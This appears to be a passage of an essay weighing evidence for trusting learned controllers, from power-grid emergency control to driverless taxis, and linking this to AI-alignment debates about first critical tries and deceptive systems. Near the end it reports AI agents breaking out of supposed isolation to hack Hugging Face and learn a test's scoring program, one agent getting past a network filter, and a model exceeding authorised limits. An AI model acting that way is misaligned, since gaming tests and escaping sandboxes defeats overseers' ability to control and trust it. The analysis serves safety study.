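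| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row corresponds to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but chance alone would not explain the gap, because even if the true average for that distance were nine, a count of three or fewer would be very unlikely. The count could also be slightly low because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

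The human crash rates come from police records for the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's taxis drive most. Waymo raises the human injury figure because drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It does not correct for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that the comparison group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary figures can understate the importance of unusual failures.

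An outside analysis supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, counts only the crashes in federal reports for 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage, and its president said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

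No grid could run this kind of comparison soon, because severe events are too rare. If existing relays fail in one of every five severe events, an engineer would need 290 events to expect 58 failures, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers in the taxi comparison. Thirty grids with one severe event a year each would take almost ten years to collect that many events.

Retraining also resets a taxi controller's safety record, but a large fleet can rebuild it quickly. A new version that drives about 14 million miles without a serious crash is very probably better than the average human driver at avoiding them. Waymo's fleet drove 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it covers 14 million in less than four weeks. Evidence about fatal crashes takes longer to collect. By the failure-free bound, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches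 human drivers, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

Waymo decides whether to release software using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. After the release, it uses the crash record to check whether the argument held. A grid company could write a safety case for an emergency policy, but it would have to wait decades for the same check.

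### When every taxi needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, so many requests arrived at once that the company could not keep up. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo then had the whole fleet pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

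Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. Counted as separate tests, those signals would be thousands of successes, but for the city the outage was one event, and the service failed in it. The cars had encountered dark signals before, over millions of ordinary miles, but there had probably been few occasions when a whole district went dark and every car needed help from the same staff.

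The San Francisco power outage that stalled Waymo's robotaxis resembles a grid emergency more than ordinary driving does, because one cause affected many places at once and removed the help that each of them depended on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block the way after an earthquake or during a fire. But stopping was a tolerable response in San Francisco, and Waymo could study the failure and announce a software update within days. If a learned emergency policy failed in its first regional event, its owner could update it only after the blackout.

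### Plasma control and collision avoidance

Two other controllers are closer to emergency control in speed. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues reported that a neural network had controlled the magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The network was trained in a simulator and then commanded the coils 10,000 times a second, too fast for a person to approve each action. The physicists could accept this because an experiment lasts only a few seconds. If the network loses control of the plasma, the experiment ends, and they can correct the simulator and try again. This would be harder to justify in a future fusion power station, where a sudden loss of plasma could damage the machine.

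The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. A computer works backwards through a model of two aircraft on converging paths and calculates the best instruction, such as climb or descend, for each situation. In the basic form of ACAS X, onboard equipment looks up the instruction in a large table and uses no neural network, though researchers have trained networks to replace the table on drones. A near-collision, like a severe grid disturbance, is rare and leaves only seconds to respond.

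Engineers have far more to work with when testing aircraft collision avoidance than when testing grid emergency control. The motion of two aircraft is simple to model, and radar records show how aircraft approach one another in ordinary traffic. Test pilots can fly a staged encounter at a safe vertical distance while the equipment receives a false altitude or a stricter threshold. Grid engineers also have records of ordinary disturbances, but these are too mild to show how motors and solar plants behave in a collapse.

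### The five features scored

The table scores each controller on the five features that make emergency control hard to trust. A score of 0 means the feature is little or no obstacle, 1 a partial obstacle, and 2 a serious one. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Controller | Decisive situations are rare | They differ from one another | Actions cannot be undone in time | No person can step in | Full tests are unsafe | Total |
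|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boiler and turbine tuning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow control of a transmission grid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plasma control in an experimental reactor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Driverless taxis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nuclear reactor protection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
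| Defence against a large missile attack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Grid emergency control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Driverless taxis score 0 for rarity because it is measured across the whole fleet, which would have a serious crash about every nine days at its current mileage if it crashed as often as human drivers. They score 1 for human help because remote staff can answer a question from a stopped car but can't apply its brakes. Collision avoidance scores lower than taxis on the difficulty of undoing an action because the warning comes tens of seconds ahead and the equipment can reverse its instruction.

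Emergency control scores highest, but the table can't prove that it is the hardest case. The five features came from studying emergency control, so it scores the maximum on each, and no choice of weights could move another controller above it. A list based on missile defence would have included an opponent who studies the system for weaknesses, and one based on nuclear reactors would have included the scale of the harm. Because the totals leave out harm, slow grid control scores the same as boiler tuning, although a bad action on the grid could affect a whole region. That risk may be one reason slow grid control has advanced less far.

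### What could take the place of this evidence

Repetition did most of the work for cooling and taxis. Emergency control has no equivalent, because even shadow operation would mostly record quiet periods.

Engineers accepted the plasma controller because they could tolerate its failure. No large grid is expendable in this way, but a small one can come close. A university campus or an island with its own generators could let a learned policy shed load in a staged emergency, with hospitals on separate supplies and customers warned in advance. If the policy failed, customers would lose power for a few hours, and the engineers could correct the simulator and repeat the test. The results would be good evidence about that small grid but weaker evidence about a continental one, where distant generators swing against each other and cascading failures spread from region to region.

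The choice of equipment can also make actions easier to undo. A battery can deliver power for half a second and stop, whereas a disconnected district has to wait for a crew or a cautious restart. A battery's inverter can often absorb reactive power too, a capability Spain lacked in April 2025. A policy restricted to batteries could take small real actions during everyday disturbances, and engineers could measure the response, as Bonneville does with its braking resistor. Its scores for undoing actions and for testing might each fall from 2 to 1. The policy would still be limited by the size and location of the batteries, and a failure to act in time could not be undone.

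Emergency grid control has no comparable substitute for a person who can step in. The San Francisco failure suggests that even slow human help is unreliable when many controllers need it at once, as they would in a grid emergency.

Su and colleagues propose introducing learned controllers gradually, first in small grids and buildings, then in regional dispatch, and finally in critical tasks such as keeping frequency stable. In the early stages, utilities would learn how to maintain one, handle missing data and keep track of software versions. Success in dispatch would be weak evidence that a controller is ready for critical tasks, though, since it can spend years moving power between stations without having to respond to a stalled motor.

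### Reactors and missile defence

Nuclear reactor protection is also a strong candidate for the hardest case. The system monitors readings such as temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction, and drops the control rods when one crosses a limit. It may never face a major accident, engineers cannot stage one to test it, and a failure could spread radioactive material over a large area.

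The decision is easier, however, because stopping the chain reaction is right in nearly every serious fault. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner money and takes a power station off the grid, but it leaves the reactor in a safer state, provided that cooling continues. Designers can therefore set the limits cautiously and accept some false alarms. They can also test the measuring channels one at a time and test the rods by dropping them during a planned shutdown. Operators can shut the reactor down by hand if they see something the system has missed. Simple thresholds do this job well, so a learned policy would add little and would need a great deal of evidence to justify its use.

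An emergency grid controller can't be cautious in the same way as learned controllers already in service, because shedding load stops one kind of collapse and speeds up another. This is probably the largest difference between them, and the table has no column for it.

Missile defence is harder to rule out as the hardest case. The system has to tell warheads from decoys and aircraft, and an attacker will try to make the real event unlike every test. Neither a missed warhead nor a mistaken interception can be undone. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. No system has ever had to defend against a large nuclear attack, and one failure would do far more harm than any blackout.

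Missile defence has advantages that emergency control lacks. Armed forces can fire interceptors at target missiles over an empty test range, so the basic engagement has a real record, though a test with one target is weak evidence of how a system would handle an attack with hundreds. Long-range missiles take about half an hour to arrive, which gives people time to authorise a response, though not to choose each interceptor. Defence against short-range rockets has a stronger record, because Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted thousands of them in real attacks. If learned control of missile defence expanded, the short-range systems could build up a record much as driverless taxis have done.

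The claim that emergency control is the hardest case for trusting a learned policy holds better for policies that researchers have openly built and tested for civilian equipment than for every imaginable use. Among the cases compared here, only emergency control combines rare and varied events with the lack of any safe default, and each of the others has at least one source of evidence that a large grid cannot supply. A reasonable person could still call defence against a large nuclear attack harder, depending on how they weigh an intelligent opponent against the impossibility of a full test. Unpublished military programmes could also change the ranking.

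The narrower claim is also limited to policies with full authority to shed load across a large grid. A policy that controls only batteries, or that runs on a campus able to tolerate an afternoon without power, is more comparable to driverless taxis.

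## The general argument about systems whose first failure may be catastrophic

Nobody can stage a large missile attack, a reactor accident or the collapse of a continental grid to see how the defences perform. Some writers on advanced AI have built a general argument on this difficulty. They have in mind AI systems far more capable than people, but the reasoning also applies to an emergency policy on the day of its first cascade. Its steps are scattered over essays by several writers, and they come to four premises and a conclusion:

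- Testing cannot reproduce the decisive situation.
- Evidence from milder situations transfers only in part.
- Nobody can undo an error made in the decisive situation.
- Nobody can step in while the system is making it.
- Experience before first use therefore cannot justify trusting the system.

The argument needs both premises: that a failure cannot be undone, and that the system cannot be tested beforehand in realistic conditions. A skydiver cannot undo a parachute failure, but the manufacturer can first drop hundreds of parachutes with weights attached. A theatre cannot rehearse in front of a real first-night audience, but it can rewrite the second act before the next evening. Even with both premises, the conclusion is too strong. If evidence from milder situations transfers in part, it can justify some trust. Whether that is enough depends on how much transfers and how bad a failure would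 be, and most of the disagreement is about these two quantities.

### Risks that allow no second attempt

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. People can rebuild or cope after an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples its victims. An existential risk is terminal for humanity. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee them and pay for prevention in advance. He added that milder versions of some existential disasters occur, such as small meteor impacts, which help scientists estimate the probability of a large one, but that most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

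Bostrom's earliest example of a human-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some feared would set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists could not safely find out by trying, so they calculated beforehand that it would not, trusting the test on the basis of physics. The general argument rules out experience as a source of trust, but leaves open what other sources might provide.

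Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and the essay is about alignment, the task of making such a system act as its developers intend. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs an AI system capable enough to kill everyone if its alignment has failed. Developers can learn from weaker systems until then, but afterwards "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

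Yudkowsky gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not transfer to more capable ones. A more capable system has options that the weaker one lacked, and flaws that developers patched at a safe level may come back. Some problems may first appear only when a system is already dangerous, such as seeing a real chance to get rid of its operators, or deception, where it behaves well because it is being watched. Yudkowsky guesses that deception would emerge about midway through these problems, so about half of them would first appear after developers could no longer take good behaviour at face value. He adds that declining to build such systems would not solve the problem, because the hardware is widespread and other developers would build them within a couple of years.

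Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its tenth chapter treats the alignment of superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best human minds, as a "cursed problem". The companion page *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the task as reliably getting useful work from such a system without a catastrophe, and discusses how useful comparisons with other hard problems in history are.

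Two of the comparisons in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), are space probes. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and its designers had made it possible to correct its software by radio from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Mars Observer, launched in 1992, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months without gravity.

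### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, has described two settings that show when the argument applies. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average performance over a long period counts. Developers keep retraining the system on its latest decisions, so although it may do badly for a while after conditions change, it adapts, and the total harm from the distribution shift stays small.

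Christiano expects the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to be at most of the order of

ρ · k · √T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before the system can be retrained on new data. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler kinds of learning. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

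Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions worth one unit each, no decision can lose more than one unit, and retraining is immediate. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives a shortfall of about 100 units, or 1% of the total. If a single decision can lose all 10,000 units, the formula gives a million, which is 100 times the total at stake and so provides no assurance.

Data-centre cooling fits the low-stakes setting well, but emergency control does not, because one decision can bring down the whole grid. A policy also cannot learn from an event in time to help with it. The quickest adaptation in the HADREC project took 5.3 minutes, or about 3,200 decisions at ten a second, whereas the grid in the example of the 10% shortfall reaches 47.5 Hz after 40 decisions.

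Christiano's older post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes the high-stakes setting. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. Christiano's model includes a judge who can tell, from a record of what a system observed and did, whether it made a catastrophic decision. During training, developers may consult the judge as often as they like, on invented records as well as real ones. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe means failure.

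There are far too many possible environments for developers to run the system in all of them, penalize each catastrophe in training, and repeat until none remain. Christiano therefore suggests using an adversary, a second program rewarded for finding situations in which the first one fails. Before each real use, the adversary gets a fixed number of attempts, and if any succeeds, the system goes back to training. He says that this approach has serious problems and cannot work on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* goes beyond adversaries and also considers estimating the probability that a model will produce a catastrophic output. Such an estimate holds only for a stated distribution of inputs, as do estimates from rare-event simulation of a grid.

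Christiano's 2016 model closely describes emergency control, with the simulator as the judge. But it assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens, which a reader of the post called a strong assumption. The assumption is false for the grid, since a policy that could only shed load would have had no good option in Spain by 12:33:19. Under Christiano's definition, a system is not at fault if it faced something it could not reasonably be expected to handle. For a grid, engineers would have to decide before training which events a policy must survive. The adversary would search only among those events, and it could not find a failure that the simulator cannot produce.

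### What smaller failures can teach

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argues that researchers can still learn a lot beforehand. They can study toy versions of alignment failures, including deception, in systems too weak to do much harm. If they fail to solve deception, they lose anyway, and if they solve it, they can study the problems it would have hidden. He also expects developers to keep training as capability gradually rises, so no system would have to make one large jump from safe to dangerous conditions. He thinks weaker AI will be speeding up research, including alignment research, long before any AI could overpower humanity.

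Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and that nobody should trust such a system until alignment is solved. The disagreement is partly about whether alignment research needs genius or a great deal of competent work that people can check. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

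Christiano is as worried as Yudkowsky that failures in service may not force companies to solve alignment until it is too late. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what fails, but companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Grid companies could face a less dramatic version of this problem. A learned policy that lets an operator send more power over existing lines earns money every day, but those earnings are not evidence of how it will act in a cascade.

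The debate resumed under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, where readers disagreed about whether Christiano had misread him. Yudkowsky's defenders said he had never claimed people would learn nothing before the critical try, only that they would not learn enough. Others answered that the essay's historical examples show that such problems can be very hard, but not how much of that learning will transfer in the case of AI. The second group seems right about the examples. Mars Observer shows that good physics and careful tests can still miss something, but many other probes reached their destinations.

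Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, links the critical try to the first moment at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He offers the moon landing, which worked the first time, as a counterexample to general pessimism about such tries. People usually succeed at them by practising at lower stakes in similar enough conditions. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander most of the way down to the moon's surface. Carlsmith thinks the core worry about AI is that no such rehearsal is possible. He would prefer developers to avoid critical tries where they can, by ensuring that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

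One reader of Yudkowsky's essay restated the problem in terms of control theory, arguing that a failure becomes irretrievable when a system drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking lost its only means of correction, and nobody could see Mars Observer drifting. Yudkowsky's third example is the fall of France in 1940. The French command expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, leaving time to move troops, and it misjudged both the advance and its own response. An advantage of this version of the argument is that people can measure both speeds in some cases. In Spain, for example, the voltage rose faster than anyone could connect the reactors by hand.

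### Warnings from AI agents in 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 bears on whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that a large group of its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. It concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

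Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved a model planned for October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

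This supports Christiano's expectation in one respect, because a serious failure came before a catastrophic one, outsiders could study it, and the developer slowed down. But the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. The September incident also shows that the first round of corrections was not enough. Nobody yet knows whether the lessons will hold for much more capable systems, which is the question Yudkowsky raised.

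### Where the grid fits the argument

Ordinary faults on a large grid are too mild to show how equipment behaves in a collapse, so the premise about milder evidence holds there almost without qualification. Correcting a mild problem can also do harm, as in Spain, where the operators' response to the oscillations raised the voltage. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about patched flaws returning at a higher level of danger, because people fit a correction to the problem they have seen.

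The assumption that nobody can step in holds more strictly for the grid than for present AI agents. OpenAI needed days to find the cause of the July attack and contain it, and it had that time. During a cascade on the grid, only equipment can act in time. A backup relay that depends on the policy's measurements or communication links has Viking's weakness, because one fault could disable both the controller and the means of correcting it.

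Errors during a cascade are also irreversible, as the argument requires. But the two cases differ once the event is over, because a blackout is endurable for a society rather than terminal, in Bostrom's terms. Spain and Portugal had their transmission grids running again by the next morning. Engineers can investigate the failure and try again. A blackout can still be terminal for some people, such as a patient who relies on a breathing machine at home, and Bostrom warns that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

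### Many grids and a known physics

Other grids can also learn from the failure. Suppose thirty grids run policies with the same flaw, each grid has one severe event a year, and the flaw makes the policy fail in one kind of event that accounts for a tenth of them. The first blackout would come after about four months on average. If the other 29 operators took a month to switch their policies off, there would be about a one in five chance of a second blackout during that month. The flaw would usually cause only one blackout, which would be terrible for the country affected but would let the other 29 avoid the same failure. Nobody could learn from the first failure of a superintelligent system if it killed everyone.

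Grid operators do not learn from one another's failures as easily as this calculation suggests. The 2024 incident in south-east Europe had root causes similar to those of the 2025 Iberian blackout, but did not prevent it. Policies trained for different grids would also differ, so an operator might reasonably but wrongly believe that a flaw found in another grid's policy did not affect its own. A grid can be restored after a blackout, but learned control might not get another chance. If a policy blacked out a country, its owner would probably remove it for good, and regulators elsewhere might ban other learned policies. Researchers would then have very little experience from which to improve the next version.

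The physics of the grid is largely known, which weakens the premise that testing cannot reproduce the decisive situation. The swing equation describes a collapse as well as normal operation. In this respect the grid resembles the atomic test of 1945, where calculation could replace trial. Nobody has equations that predict what an AI system will do once it is far more capable than the people who trained it.

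This advantage has limits, because Mars Observer's engineers also knew the physics and still lost the spacecraft. The Spanish simulations lacked information about the equipment, such as the voltages at which plants would really disconnect. Engineers can collect such facts before the next event by checking the settings of large plants one at a time and asking inverter manufacturers how their products behave at high voltage. This is slow and will not find every surprise. But grid engineers know what kind of information they are missing, while researchers trying to foresee the behaviour of a superintelligent system often do not.

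Operators can also wait before deploying a learned policy. Much of the urgency in Yudkowsky's argument comes from the claim that careless developers will go ahead if careful ones hold back. Red Eléctrica has no rival that would take over load shedding in Spain if it declined to install a neural network. The drawback is that fixed schemes fit the grid less well as inertia falls, but waiting gives operators time to measure plant settings and improve simulators.

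### A policy with no reason to deceive

The hardest part of the argument is that an AI system that can plan could behave well under test and misbehave once more is at stake. Yudkowsky compares such testing to judging whether a person can be trusted with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten. A thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing and wait. Another reader of the essay suggested that the argument's importance depends on whether a system would hide its aims in this way. A misaligned system that seeks power and hides it may allow only one try, whereas people will usually be able to correct one that merely blunders.

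The 2019 load-shedding network can fail only by mistake, not by deception, because nothing in its training rewarded it for distinguishing a test from real use. Given the same readings, it will take the same action in a laboratory as in a substation. Engineers can therefore take at face value both the failures found by an adversarial search and the good responses to recorded readings. But they cannot know whether a real emergency will produce readings like the ones they tested.

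A policy can still unintentionally do better in tests than on the grid by benefiting from errors in the simulator. This may look like deception to an operator, but the remedies are different. Better data on motors and plants would reduce the gap for a simple network, while a system that set out to pass its tests might pass the improved ones too. The METR finding about the scoring program shows why this matters for AI agents, which can try to figure out the test itself. If a utility let a general-purpose agent run emergency control, or design the policy that does, it would lose much of the advantage of using a simple network.

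### What each debate can take from the other

Operators could follow Carlsmith's aim of avoiding critical tries by capping load shedding, which limits the damage from false actions, and by installing a new policy on one grid at a time, which limits the damage to the region. They could also apply Carlsmith's distinction between learning something and learning enough. A utility that presents a year of shadow operation as evidence should say which failures that year could and could not have revealed.

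Christiano worries that commercial success will hide an unsolved problem. A policy's owner could also guard against this by writing down, before the policy enters service, what would lead to its removal. Examples include a command to shed load during an ordinary fault, or the discovery that a plant disconnects at a voltage the simulator treats as safe. These conditions are easier to agree on beforehand than later, when heavier line loading already depends on the policy.

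AI developers could learn from how grid engineers investigate failures. Even the Iberian panel struggled to get data from some of the companies involved. After an AI incident, the company whose system failed may hold all the evidence, so rules on preserving records and admitting outsiders need to exist beforehand. The European thresholds would probably have excluded a cascade that was stopped in time. If AI developers report only successful breaches, they will likewise lose evidence about which safeguards worked.

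AI developers can also use the grid's experience to judge how much evidence a period without incidents provides. Only occasions that test a system count as evidence of its reliability, and retraining resets the count. If a developer reports that a model has run for six months without a serious incident, one could ask how many times in those months the model had both the opportunity to cause such an incident and some reason to do so.
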